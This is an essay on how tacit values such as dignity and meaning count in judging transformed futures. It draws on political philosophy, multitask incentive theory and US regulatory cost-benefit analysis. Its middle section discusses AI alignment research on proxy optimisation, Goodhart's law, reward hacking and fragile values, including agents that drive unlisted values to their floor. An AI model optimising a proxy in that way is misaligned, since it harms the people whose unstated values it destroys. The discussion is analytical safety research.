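# How tacit values such as dignity and meaning weigh in judgements about transformed futures

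## What tacit values are and what it means to override them

A tacit value is one that shapes a person's judgement even though they seldom state it and may be unable to state it fully. Dignity and meaning are the usual examples. Tacit values matter most when people compare whole ways of living, because these comparisons tend to rely on what is easy to list and count, such as life expectancy, income and reported happiness. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied such values, often under other names, and disagree about how much weight these values deserve in decisions about the future.

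In two hypothetical future societies, people live equally long and healthy lives, earn the same, and report the same happiness in surveys. People in the first society govern themselves. They choose and dismiss their rulers, run their own towns, and live with the results. In the second, a competent and kind administration governs for them. It mistreats nobody and makes no more errors than the citizens of the first society do. Most people would probably prefer the first society, but many would find it hard to say why, because the example rules out the reasons that come to mind first, such as the risk that the administrators will become corrupt or let the hospitals run down.

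In 1840, Alexis de Tocqueville described something close to the managed society in *Democracy in America*. The ruling power in his chapter *What Sort of Despotism Democratic Nations Have to Fear* is mild, plans ahead and attends to small details. It works willingly for people's happiness but insists on being the only judge of what that happiness is. Tocqueville compared it to a parent who wants the children to stay children. He thought it could coexist with some of the outward forms of liberty, so the self-government that people prefer must involve more than those forms.

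In *Considerations on Representative Government*, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He granted for the sake of argument that such a despot would provide good laws, sound justice, and light and fair taxes, although he remarked that only an all-seeing king could do so. But he argued that people who grew up under this rule would be mentally passive. They would have little reason to think about public matters, since their thinking could have no effect, and their feelings would shrink along with their field of action. Mill also predicted that such a nation would decline, and quite possibly fall to a stronger despot or a more energetic neighbour. The example of the two societies rules out that decline by stipulation, but it doesn't rule out his claim that people who decide nothing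 together have become less than they could have been, however well off they are.

Perhaps those who prefer self-government simply don't believe the stipulation. They may suspect that kind managers never stay kind for long, in which case their preference rests on a tacit prediction rather than a tacit value. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed an experimental method for separating the intrinsic value of a right to decide from its value as a means, and found that a large majority of their subjects valued the right beyond its usefulness. A later set of experiments in France and Japan, *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), compared the desires for independence from others, for power and for self-reliance as possible motives. Subjects in both countries valued control for its own sake, and only self-reliance was a significant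 motive. These experiments tested individual decisions in a laboratory, so they cannot settle how anyone would compare two constitutions, but they are evidence against the idea that people want to decide only because of the results they expect. The finding on motives is also a little hard to square with explaining the preference as plain dislike of being ruled. It fits better with Mill, whose complaint was about people who no longer do things for themselves.

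### Why a value goes unstated

Some values go unstated because people take them for granted. A family looking for a care home lists fees, staffing and distance as criteria, but not that the nurses should speak to their grandfather as an adult. They would add that at once if someone asked, or after one visit to a home where the nurses talked down to residents.

However, a value may go unstated either because everybody assumes it or because hardly anybody holds it, and one has to look at how people judged and behaved to tell which. Neither the United States Declaration of Independence nor the Constitution mentions human dignity, and the history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dignity* suggests that this was not because the founders thought it too obvious to write down. Until about 1830–1850, the English word had no settled use for a worth that all persons have without earning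 it; Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 gave it a meaning close to high rank. Frederick Douglass and Sojourner Truth, among others, described how far the new republic was from honouring any such worth.

Other values are hard to put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued that people know some things they cannot tell, such as how to ride a bicycle. He distinguished two kinds of awareness. A cyclist attends to the ride, and is aware of his many small muscular adjustments only through what they contribute to staying upright. If he turned his whole attention to them, he could no longer ride. Recognising a face works similarly. The British police then built up likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but even these pictures were only one clue among several. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected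 accomplice, and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking.

Polanyi was writing about skill and recognition, so applying his idea to values extends it. The lawyer Oscar Schachter noticed something similar about dignity. In a 1983 article quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that people generally assume they can recognise a violation of dignity even when nobody can define the term. For example, a daughter watches a care assistant feed her father quickly and competently while chatting over his head to a colleague. She is sure that something is wrong, but she cannot name a rule that the assistant has broken.

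Polanyi pointed out that someone can be entirely wrong about how he keeps his balance on a bicycle and still cycle happily. Similarly, a poor explanation of a preference does not show that the preference has no good ground. But a cyclist who balances badly falls off, and whether Fuchs had met the man in the film is a matter of fact. Judgements about dignity have no comparable test that everyone accepts, so confidence in them is harder to check. Something tacit may still be put into words later, at least in part. Polanyi allowed that careful study can identify some of the particulars on which a skill depends, and he thought that taking a whole apart deepens one's grasp of it, provided one then puts it back together.

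Other values are easy to name, but people refuse to put a price on them. Suppose a government wants to flood a valley for a reservoir, and the villagers tell the engineers what their fields are worth but refuse to give a figure for the graveyard. They think that naming a sum would already treat their dead as something for sale. Psychologists call exchanging something held sacred for something ordinary, such as money, a taboo trade-off. Immanuel Kant gave the refusal its best-known philosophical form when he wrote that human beings have no price, only an incomparable worth, which his English translators usually call "dignity". In such cases people state the value but not how much it weighs against other things.

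### Dignity, meaning and transformed futures

The word "dignity" has several meanings, including graceful bearing, living up to one's standards, noble rank and the equal worth of all human beings. Two senses matter most for judging future societies, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes them in *Dignity and Enhancement* (2008).

Dignity as status is a worth that all persons have equally, without earning it, and that forbids treating them in certain ways. On Kant's view, nobody can have more of it than anyone else. Slavery and torture are its clearest violations. Bostrom and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both call this "human dignity", but the encyclopedia reserves the word "status" for high social position.

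Dignity as a quality is an excellence of character or bearing that comes in degrees. Bostrom took his account of it from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who associated it with composure, a certain distance and invulnerability, and a quiet power of self-assertion. Kolnai also saw it in cats and in the high plateau of Old Castile, where questions of rights do not arise.

The two senses of dignity raise different questions about the managed society, and neither has an obvious answer. Its administrators humiliate nobody, but some philosophers hold that dignity as status includes the standing to make claims on others and to have a say. If they are right, the administrators wrong even the people they treat well. As for dignity as a quality, people who never have to stand firm about anything may well be composed, but they will get little practice in self-assertion. They could therefore do well on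 half of Kolnai's list and badly on the rest.

Meaning is what makes a life or activity worth caring about apart from the pleasure it gives. A man who spends a year nursing his dying wife may say that it was the least happy year of his life and that he would not have wanted to miss it. Both can be true because the first is about happiness and the second is about meaning. For the same reason, two societies with equal happiness scores may differ in how much their people have to care about.

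Survey evidence supports the weaker claim that people want more than happiness. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that each described several aspects of life, and used the choices to estimate how much a small improvement in each aspect counted. Happiness and life satisfaction counted heavily, and so did family, health, security, freedom and values. None of these is quite the same as meaning. The researchers also supplied the wording, which matters for tacit values in general. Respondents who might never have mentioned freedom unprompted could still give it weight, but the results could not include an aspect that nobody had managed to put into words.

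A transformed future is a society in which bodies, work, relationships or the dominant kind of being differ in kind from today's. Examples include a world where no one needs to work and one where people live for a thousand years or have redesigned their own emotions. Doubling everyone's income would not be enough. The managed society is a mild case, since its people have the same bodies as we do and much the same comforts, but a different relation to their rulers. The distinction matters because everyday surroundings protect many unstated values. A plan to abolish work has to include an explicit aim that people should still have reasons to get up in the morning, because it would change the customs that now provide those reasons. A town's plan for a bypass can leave that aim unstated because it keeps those customs in place.

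Dignity and meaning have become the standard examples partly because each can go unstated for all of the reasons above. People take them for granted until something threatens them, struggle to define them, and resent being asked to put a price on them. Debates about changing human nature have also drawn attention to dignity, which, as Bostrom notes, is invoked mostly by critics of human enhancement. Dignity is still largely tacit, even though the word is common in public documents. By Bostrom's figures, it appeared in about four constitutions between 1900 and 1945 and in more than 37 between 1945 and 1997, but the judgements that would give it content remain mostly unstated. Bostrom remarks that the word is vague enough for every party to declare its allegiance without committing itself to any particular course of action.

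With other tacit values too, people sense a loss even when the measurable results stay the same or improve. Authenticity is the demand that a person's feelings and traits be her own. Bostrom imagines three people who stay equally calm under stress, one by temperament, one after years of inner growth, and one by taking an antidepressant. Many would hesitate to admire the third person as much as the second, though Bostrom thinks this hesitation may fade if she takes the drug steadily, by her own choice and in line with her deepest wishes. Self-government was the difference between the two societies described at the start. Continuity with the past is at stake when a city replaces its old quarter with housing that is better on every measure the planners have.

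### What "overridden" can mean

Suppose a government builds the managed society, and its opponents complain that it has overridden the value of self-government. They may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the planners never considered the value. The planners compared health, income and happiness because those were the figures they had, and self-government did not come up. If the planners, or the people they act for, do hold the value, this is a mistake on anyone's view, because the decision left out something that mattered to them. Even a welfarist, who thinks that only how well off individuals are matters in itself, can agree. She may conclude that self-government deserves no weight of its own, but she has to consider it to reach that conclusion, and she will want to know whether losing it makes people worse off. Leaving out a minor matter to save effort is different, because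 the planners have then at least judged it minor.

Or they may mean that the planners counted the value but judged that something else mattered more. Suppose the example is changed so that people in the managed society live five years longer. The planners think hard about what self-government is worth and choose the five years. They may have chosen wrongly, but giving up one good thing for another is an ordinary part of deciding and not in general an error. People dispute how much weight each good should get and, for dignity as status, whether weighing is permissible at all. If dignity is incommensurable with other goods, meaning that no common scale measures both, then no number of extra years simply adds up to more than dignity. Those who favour weighing reply that a government which refuses to compare the two must still choose between them.

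The third complaint is that the government has changed what people value, so nobody misses what was lost. Tocqueville expected this of his mild despotism because he thought equality had prepared people to endure such management and often to see it as a benefit. Mill wrote of subjects whose minds are "formed by, and consenting to, this abdication of their own energies". These people would report no grievance in a survey. Both men still counted the result as a loss, judging it by a standard the people no longer shared.

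The most disputed of these questions is whether that is legitimate. All values come from somewhere, so a value is not suspect merely because an upbringing or a government helped to form it. Some values are also no loss when they vanish. Dignity once meant chiefly high rank and the deference that came with it, and few people now want that order back. An aristocrat of 1755 shown the present day might have said that the world had forgotten dignity and had not even noticed. It is hard to say how his lament differs from Mill's without first deciding which value deserved to survive.

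Mill's own remarks suggest a test that avoids this. He held that any education that makes people more than machines leads them, in the long run, to claim control of their own actions. On that view, contentment under a good despot is suspect because it depends on keeping people's faculties unused and would not last once those faculties developed. The test has some force, but it rests on a prediction that could fail. A highly educated people might look closely at the managed society and be satisfied with it.

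Two questions remain. The factual question is how values that people hold stop affecting their decisions when nobody has decided to give them up. The ethical question is whether such values should count in choosing a future, even when the people who hold them cannot explain them and the people who will live in that future would not notice they were gone.

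## How pursuing a stated objective drives down what it leaves out

Kindness takes nurses' time, which is limited, so a hospital board that looks only at waiting times will keep approving changes that shorten them by leaving nurses less time to be kind. Kindness disappears from the wards, even though the board may have nothing against it and nobody decided to give it up.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of story mathematically. The agent in the model is a robot, but the mathematics would apply equally to a ministry or company that pursued its target as single-mindedly.

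### The model and its theorem

The model describes the world by a set of attributes, and a person values having more of each if the rest stay the same. But increasing any attribute uses some of a limited shared resource, such as time, land or money, so once that resource is fully used, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

The person cannot list every attribute she values, so she gives the robot a proxy that depends on only some of them. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the limit allows. If the proxy has no highest value, the robot keeps raising it forever. The robot gives no weight to the missing attributes when it chooses what to change.

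If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If dignity were still above its floor, the robot could use up a little of it to improve health and raise the proxy, so the process would not have ended. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result is unsurprising and need not be bad, since the floor may be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for any level of value, the possible worlds at least that good must form a compact set, which here means bounded and including its own edges. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, some attribute that the proxy leaves out must have a low enough minimum. Under these conditions, a robot pursuing any proxy that leaves something out and increases with whatever it includes will eventually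 bring total value down to any chosen level, provided the minimum is low enough for that level. The first condition is also necessary, because without it a robot could pursue some incomplete proxy without ruin.

The proof starts with any level of value, however low. Among all possible worlds at least that good, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score. Slightly reducing a missing attribute in that world frees resources to increase a listed one. If the attribute's lower limit allows this, the resulting world is possible and has a higher proxy score than every world that meets the chosen level. A robot that keeps raising the score must therefore end up in a world below that level.

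### Half as rich again and no better off

A hypothetical society that values health, wealth and dignity shows the size of the effect. Its total value is √health + √wealth + √dignity, where each quantity is the number of units of resources given to it. Because of the square roots, each further unit given to any one of them adds less value than the one before.

The society starts with 60 units and splits them evenly, which gives a value of 13.42. Its resources then grow to 90, but its government pursues only health and wealth. The split becomes 45, 45 and 0, and the value is still 13.42 despite the 50% increase in resources. An even split of the 90 units would have given 16.43.

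The two figures match exactly because, with these square roots, neglecting one of three attributes always lowers value as much as losing a third of all resources. If the economy kept growing, the society would pass its old level of value, but it would always have only the value it could have achieved with two-thirds of its resources.

| Health, wealth, dignity | Value with square roots | Value with logarithms |
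|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 (the start) | 13.42 | 8.99 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 16.43 | 10.20 |
| 35, 35, 20 | 16.30 | 10.11 |
| 40, 40, 10 | 15.81 | 9.68 |
| 44.5, 44.5, 1 | 14.34 | 7.59 |
| 45, 45, 0 | 13.42 | no lower limit |

The last column replaces each square root with a natural logarithm. When dignity falls to zero, the first society loses only what dignity used to contribute, because the square root of zero is zero. But the logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number, and it drops by 6.9 each time dignity shrinks a thousandfold. Moving the last unit from dignity to health and wealth adds only about 0.02 to their part of the total, which is too little to offset the drop.

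More growth hardly helps either. If dignity has shrunk to a thousandth of a unit, the society needs about 5,660 units of resources to get back to its starting value of 8.99. If dignity shrinks by another factor of a thousand, it needs about 179,000, and if dignity falls to zero, no amount of resources can restore that value.

The theorem's conditions hold here if one measures each attribute by its logarithm. No attribute can use more than 90 units, so if one falls too close to zero, the other two cannot keep the sum of the logarithms above a given level. Nothing stops dignity from falling as close to zero as the government's plans require.

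How alarming the theorem is therefore depends on whether other goods can make up for lost dignity. Someone who thinks long life and comfort can make up for it will find the square roots more natural, while someone who thinks a life without any dignity is ruined, however long and comfortable, will prefer the logarithms. Neither formula suits a follower of Kant, who would refuse to trade any dignity for long life or comfort.

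### Paying for what can be measured

Economists had found a similar pattern in employment thirty years earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employees receive a fixed wage when their employers could pay them by results. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

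In the model, a worker divides her effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for a measured task makes her work harder, but it also directs her attention to that task, because she forgoes some of the bonus when she spends time on anything else. For the teacher, the best bonus for basic skills is proportional to B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for higher-order thinking. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task adds to the burden of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much effort on higher-order thinking adds to the burden of further effort on it. The more the two tasks compete, the smaller the bonus should be, and the best bonus can even be negative.

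Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that it is sometimes best to pay no bonus. A homeowner wants a builder who is punctual, careful and courteous. She can check whether he finishes on time, but she cannot easily write care and courtesy into a contract. If the job is worthless to her without any care, and the builder can switch his attention freely between punctuality and care, then any bonus for punctuality will draw all of his attention away from care. So she does best to pay a flat fee. The result assumes that people do some work willingly without a bonus, which seems true of most builders and teachers.

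Employers have other remedies, such as giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. But all these remedies require the employer to know that the measure leaves something out. The homeowner knows that she wants courtesy, but if the missing value were tacit, she might not realize she wanted it until after the builder had gone.

The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives no weight to anything off its list, whereas the teacher presumably cares about curiosity. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the multitask model to AI systems that respond partly to their evaluation and partly to the full goal. They proved that such a system still gives the unmeasured dimensions too little. In the invented society, a government that responds half to its official figures and half to everything its citizens value would split the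 90 units 40, 40 and 10. Dignity would get a third of its proper share, but total value would be 15.81, much closer to the best possible 16.43 than to the 13.42 of a government that considers only its figures. Officials who care about dignity can therefore prevent most of the damage, even when their instructions never mention it.

### Goodhart's law

Both models help to explain Goodhart's law, usually summarised as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

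This can happen in two ways, which are easy to confuse. In 1989, according to a newspaper report that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. Her students' scores no longer reflected what they knew. In the invented society, by contrast, the figures for health and wealth are accurate throughout. People really are healthier and richer, but the figures no longer reflect how well off they are overall. Better auditing, which would have exposed the teacher, would find nothing wrong with the government's statistics.

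Goodhart's law does not by itself imply that pursuing a measure does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak version, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the real goal, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. They proved that which version applies depends on how often there are extreme gaps between the measure and the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) added a benign case, in which the measure becomes less and less informative but the goal still reaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives one set of conditions that guarantee the harmful version.

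The harm may also come with little warning. *Embedded Agency* describes cases in which a proxy works well under weak pressure and fails abruptly under strong pressure. The table shows a milder form of this. With square roots, cutting dignity from 20 units to 10 lowers the society's value by about half a point, and cutting it from 10 to zero lowers it by almost 2.4 points. A government that tried the first cut as an experiment might reasonably conclude it was safe to continue.

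### Whether the list could be completed

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that listing everything that matters is much harder than it sounds, because human values are complex and no short formula captures them. In an example from 2011, he imagined a superintelligent machine told to make people happy. It notices that happy people smile, uses smiling faces as its measure of happiness, and fills the universe with tiny smileys. Critics replied that a machine that mistook smileys for happiness would hardly be intelligent. A universe filled with real pleasure is a harder case because this reply doesn't apply to it.

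Heylighen (2026) made the argument more fully in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, using the example of a shopper. She may care about a product's price, safety, beauty, reliability and effect on the environment, and about supporting the seller, and the list grows as she thinks about it. Even if she stopped at 24 criteria, she could not say exactly how elegant a product is, or whether safety matters three times as much as sustainability or only one and a half times. Heylighen added that most of her values are also tacit. He illustrated this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and did not think to mention that he also wanted to eat and to embrace the people he loved.

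Heylighen explained the complexity of human values by evolution. Natural selection gave living things many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, such as taste, pain, fear and attachment, and kept adding new ones to correct the mistakes of the old, but it never combined them into a single score. If he is right, our brains work without a complete list of our values, so a person who tries to write one down has to create it.

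This makes it plausible that any list will be incomplete, but nobody has shown how incomplete, or that the missing items matter much. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) credit Yudkowsky with calling human value "fragile", meaning that a world optimised for a slightly altered version of it would be worthless by the original standard. A person with thousands of trivial preferences would have complex values, but not fragile ones. The story of Midas is frightening because the things he forgot, food and love, were important.

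Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from billions of texts by people who took their values for granted, so they absorb values that nobody listed for them. Heylighen thinks this makes stories of machines destroying the world for the sake of smileys or paperclips highly unrealistic. Learning values this way does weaken the inference that, because nobody can list these values, no machine can take account of them. But an agent may know about a value without acting on it. The members of the hospital board know what kindness is, and several are probably kind, yet kindness suffers because they judge each proposal by its effect on waiting times.

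### When the loss is smaller or does not happen

The theorem assumes that the listed and missing values compete for the same resources, but often they don't. Piped water makes people healthier and also spares them the humiliation of washing in the street, so a government that pursued only health would improve dignity by accident. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula allows for this. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, C₁₂ is negative and the school should raise the bonus for test scores. But pursuing one value may promote the other at first and harm it later. Once every house has a bathroom, the next gain in health might come from inspectors who check that people wash, which would undermine their dignity.

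The theorem also covers only proxies that ignore some attribute completely. As Cross and colleagues report, a 2026 review of the result by Neth objected that a proxy might instead respond to every attribute in a simplified way. Suppose the government in the invented society gives dignity a tenth of the weight it gives health and wealth. With logarithms, dignity then gets 4.3 of the 90 units, and total value is 8.97, almost what it was at the start. The government still wastes the gains from growth, but even this rough allowance for dignity makes the loss modest instead of unlimited.

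Cross and colleagues found that a proxy which responds to everything can still be disastrous under some conditions. In another of their models, an agent judges most states of the world correctly and a few wrongly. If people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong judgement can be enough to cause disaster. They imagine an agent in charge of two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. It ranks three of them just as people do, but it rates the fourth, in which two trains collide, the highest. An agent powerful enough to choose any setting will choose that one. The example shows that a small error can be fatal, but not that small errors usually are.

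Mild optimisation also limits the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but its objective includes only the first two. As the system optimises, total value rises, levels off and then falls, so stopping early would have been better than never starting or carrying on to the end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a similar result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* for agents that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent brings about a catastrophe, an incapable one does no great harm, and one with suitably limited capabilities produces good results. They add that most known cases of machines exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless,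 and that the designers could usually correct the objective.

Cross and colleagues recommend limiting optimisation on purpose. One design, the quantilizer, selects an action from the best few per cent by the agent's own standard, instead of always choosing the best one. Human institutions optimise mildly by accident, because their staff get tired, make exceptions for people they feel sorry for, and ignore instructions that seem inhuman. This inefficiency protects values that nobody wrote down, so a reform that removes it may also remove the protection.

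### What revising the objective can achieve

The third way to limit the loss is to change the objective along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this does not always help. In the worst case, the robot may destroy a large amount of a value the objective omits for a tiny gain in one it lists. Revision is then useless, and a person can avoid a loss only by switching the robot off at once.

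The prospects improve if the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an unlisted attribute only when a listed one benefits. The person should then list the attributes that matter most to her at the moment, measured by the extra value from a small increase divided by how much of the shared limit that increase uses up. Any rise in the proxy is a real improvement as long as the world stays close to where it began, but she has to draw up a new list once it has moved further. The method works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often she can revise the list, and the guaranteed gains stop once the most important unlisted attribute matters as much as the listed ones.

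Another method is to forbid the robot to change anything that is not on the list, though it is hard to hold something constant without knowing what it is. In the invented society, the ban would keep dignity at 20 units while health and wealth rose to 35 each, giving a value of 16.30, very close to the best possible.

Combining revision with this ban leads to the best outcome. At each step, the person lists only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps everything else fixed. Starting from 40 for health, 40 for wealth and 10 for dignity, she would notice that dignity had become scarce and let the robot trade wealth for it, which gives 40, 25 and 25. Health is now the least sensitive, so she would next let the robot trade it for one of the others, and the split would gradually approach 30, 30 and 30.

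All of this requires her to notice when a value has become scarce. People who can't list a tacit value in advance may still complain when it runs short, as the daughter in the care home might, and that complaint is enough to revise the objective. But the proofs assume that people's values stay the same. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, argue that values change with society and that objectives should adapt to them. Such change is a good reason to revise objectives, but it also creates a danger, because people who have come to value only what their institutions measure will not complain when other values run short.

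The theory also has practical limits. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS assessed *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one concern in its meta-review was whether the results apply to current real settings. The doubt is even greater for governments, since no government pursues a single objective without interruption or has the power to maximise it fully.

### Whether economic growth has had this effect

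The history of economic growth is a poor test of the theorem. Governments have pursued national income for generations, and it leaves out a great deal. But they have also built parks, limited working hours and protected old churches, so they never came close to the single-minded pursuit that the theorem describes. Growth also increases the total to be shared, and some of the increase may go to things that nobody counts.

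The record for values that national income leaves out is mixed. In the countries that industrialised first, people now live much longer, children no longer work in factories, and most adults have more free time. But industrial cities had filthy air for a century or more, and much wild land was permanently lost. There is no comparable record for dignity and meaning, because nobody in 1850 was asking large samples of people whether their lives felt worthwhile. The end of legal slavery and the spread of the vote were enormous gains for dignity as status, and they happened while economies were growing. But people fought for them as explicit political demands, so they are poor evidence of what growth does to values that nobody states.

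Even a good historical record would be hard to interpret, because knowing whether growth has neglected a value requires knowing how much of it people could have had with the same resources, and no historical series records that. At 35, 35 and 20, the invented society has as much dignity as it had when it was poorer, so a historian would report that growth had done dignity no harm, even though an even split would have given the society 30 units of dignity.

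## How public decisions lose values that have no number

Governments come closest to maximising a single figure when they use cost-benefit analysis. An analyst lists the effects of a proposed measure, prices as many as possible, and subtracts the costs from the benefits. In the United States, executive orders going back to the Carter and Reagan administrations require federal agencies to do this for regulations with large economic effects. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews the results. The officials who write these analyses often acknowledge in print that dignity is at stake, but it can still lose its influence between the first list of effects and the summary table.

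### From the list to the summary table

The US Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in State and Local Government Services* (2010) set new rules on making buildings accessible to disabled people. Some of the most expensive provisions required more space around the toilet in single-user rooms. Wheelchair users learn to move onto a toilet from the side, which is the safest way, and many can do it alone if there is room for the chair. Otherwise they may need another person's help with something most people do in private, so one of the values at stake was freedom from humiliation.

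The Department of Justice did list this value in its economic analysis of the new rules, as the benefit of taking part in public life without fear of embarrassment or segregation. It also listed benefits to people who never enter a building, such as knowing that they could get in if they needed to. A value that nobody mentions is lost at this stage, which is one reason to consult the public. The Department reports in *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability by Public Accommodations* that it received 4,435 comments on its draft rules. Some of them discussed how to quantify benefits that are hard to price.

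The analysts then measured the benefits mainly in time saved. They counted the time a customer takes to get to a restaurant and reach the table as part of the price of the meal, so better access lowers that price. For toilet rooms with doors that open inwards, a panel of experts estimated that the extra space would save about nine minutes per use. But time is a poor measure of humiliation, because a man whom a stranger lifts onto the toilet may finish sooner than one who manages slowly by himself.

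The analysts converted minutes into dollars using an estimate of what people's time is worth. For the rooms with inward-opening doors, the Department of Justice valued the time saved and the discomfort avoided at nearly $12 million in total. The allowance for discomfort may have captured a little of the humiliation, but the analysts had no measure for the rest, so they gave it no dollar value.

The summary table for the whole set of rules shows benefits of $22.0 billion, costs of $12.8 billion and a net gain of $9.3 billion. Freedom from humiliation adds little or nothing to these figures. The Department discussed this benefit elsewhere in the analysis and wrote that the total almost certainly understated the value of the rules, but someone who read only the table would not know what was missing.

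The omission did not endanger the rules as a package, because their priced benefits exceeded their costs. But the toilet provisions cost much more than their priced benefits. An official who kept only the provisions whose priced benefits covered their costs would have removed the toilet provisions, and the net gain in the table would have gone up.

### Tribe on soft variables

The Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe described this danger in *Trial by Mathematics*, a 1971 article about criminal trials. Some scholars had proposed that jurors use probability theory to combine the evidence. Suppose a palm print on a murder weapon matches the defendant's, and only one person in a thousand has a print like it. Jurors can calculate with that figure, but they will find it much harder to put a number on whether someone framed him, or on what he intended. Tribe feared that they would build their verdict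 around the number and pay too little attention to everything else, which he called the "dwarfing of soft variables". Factors that people can quantify are easier to work with and so more likely to affect the result, and the calculation looks complete even when it leaves something out.

In *Policy Science: Analysis or Ideology?* (1972), Tribe extended his criticism to the techniques governments use to compare policies, arguing that these techniques favour results over the process that leads to them. The managed society and the self-governing one differ only in who makes the decisions, so an analyst who compares only results will have no reason to prefer either.

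A value can be dwarfed without being left out. An official may intend to consider dignity once the arithmetic is finished, but by then she has a net figure, and dignity has become a reason to depart from it. Tribe presented this as a familiar failing but did not measure how large the effect is.

The numbers may also be less certain than they look. The net gain from the accessibility rules was $9.3 billion when the analysts discounted future costs and benefits by 7% a year, but $40.4 billion when they used 3%. Both rates are conventional, and choosing between them is a matter of judgement too.

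In *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1974), named after a Californian scheme to line a road with artificial trees, Tribe conceded that nothing in the technique itself prevents a decision-maker from giving weight to values that are hard to quantify. He blamed the tradition in which analysts work, which treats the satisfaction of individual wants as the only defensible measure of what is good. If he was right, analysts with different habits could account for these values better with the same tools.

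### Five cents a visit

The Department of Justice tried to do better with break-even analysis, which calculates how much an unpriced benefit would have to be worth for a measure to justify its cost. The department subtracted the priced benefits from the cost, then divided the remaining annual cost by the number of times a year that people with the relevant disabilities would use the new rooms.

| | Doors that open outwards | Doors that open inwards |
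|---|---|---|
| Cost remaining after priced benefits | $454 million | $266.3 million |
| The same cost per year | $32.6 million | $19.14 million |
| Uses per year | 677 million | 8.7 million |
| Break-even value per use | just under 5 cents | about $2.20 |

In rooms with outward-opening doors, users would have to value safety, independence and freedom from stigma and humiliation at a combined total of just under 5 cents a visit. The figure for rooms with inward-opening doors is about 45 times higher, because the door takes up floor space, which makes the alterations more expensive, and because fewer people benefit. Those alterations mainly help wheelchair users, whereas the extra space in rooms with outward-opening doors also helps people with other mobility disabilities.

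For the rooms with outward-opening doors, this nearly settles the matter, because we can be confident that the benefits are worth more than 5 cents a visit without knowing their exact value. Even if people used the rooms only a tenth as often as the Department expected, the benefits would have to be worth 48 cents a visit, which still seems very little.

The figure of $2.20 is harder to judge. The Department wrote that it "approximates, and probably understates" the value that wheelchair users place on these benefits, citing its own experience and informed judgement. A tenfold error would raise the figure to $22. An average per visit can also be misleading, because humiliation is not spread evenly across visits. If one visit in a thousand would otherwise have ended in a humiliating incident, preventing each incident would cost about $48 in rooms with outward-opening doors and $2,200 in the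 others, leaving aside safety and independence. Many people would still think $2,200 well spent, but they might want to know what else the money could do.

Break-even analysis is therefore most useful when the threshold is so low or so high that people agree on whether the value exceeds it. It helps much less when the threshold falls in between. If people in the managed society live five years longer, the threshold is easy to calculate, but deciding whether self-government is worth five years of each person's life is as hard as before.

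Still, the toilet rule supports Tribe's concession. Using standard methods, the Department named a value it could not price, compared it with a cost, and adopted the more expensive standard.

### Putting a price on prison rape

Two years later, the same Department put a monetary value on the harm itself. Congress had unanimously passed the Prison Rape Elimination Act, which instructed the Department to set national standards for preventing, detecting and responding to sexual abuse in prisons. The only limit was that the standards must not impose "substantial additional costs". The Department found that full compliance would raise spending by less than 1%, easily meeting that condition. But the executive orders on regulation also called for a cost-benefit analysis, so the Department produced one that ran to 168 pages.

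The Department estimated what avoiding an assault is worth to the victim. It used two economic approaches, one based on how much someone would pay to avoid a harm and the other on how much she would accept in exchange for suffering it. It divided sexual abuse into 17 categories and gave each a dollar value. It had first suggested that rape without physical force was one-fifth as bad as rape with force, but after critical comments from the public it gave the two the same value. The Department could then calculate how many assaults the standards would have to prevent to justify their cost, while leaving open how many they would prevent. In the toilet rule, it had instead estimated the number of uses and left the value of dignity open.

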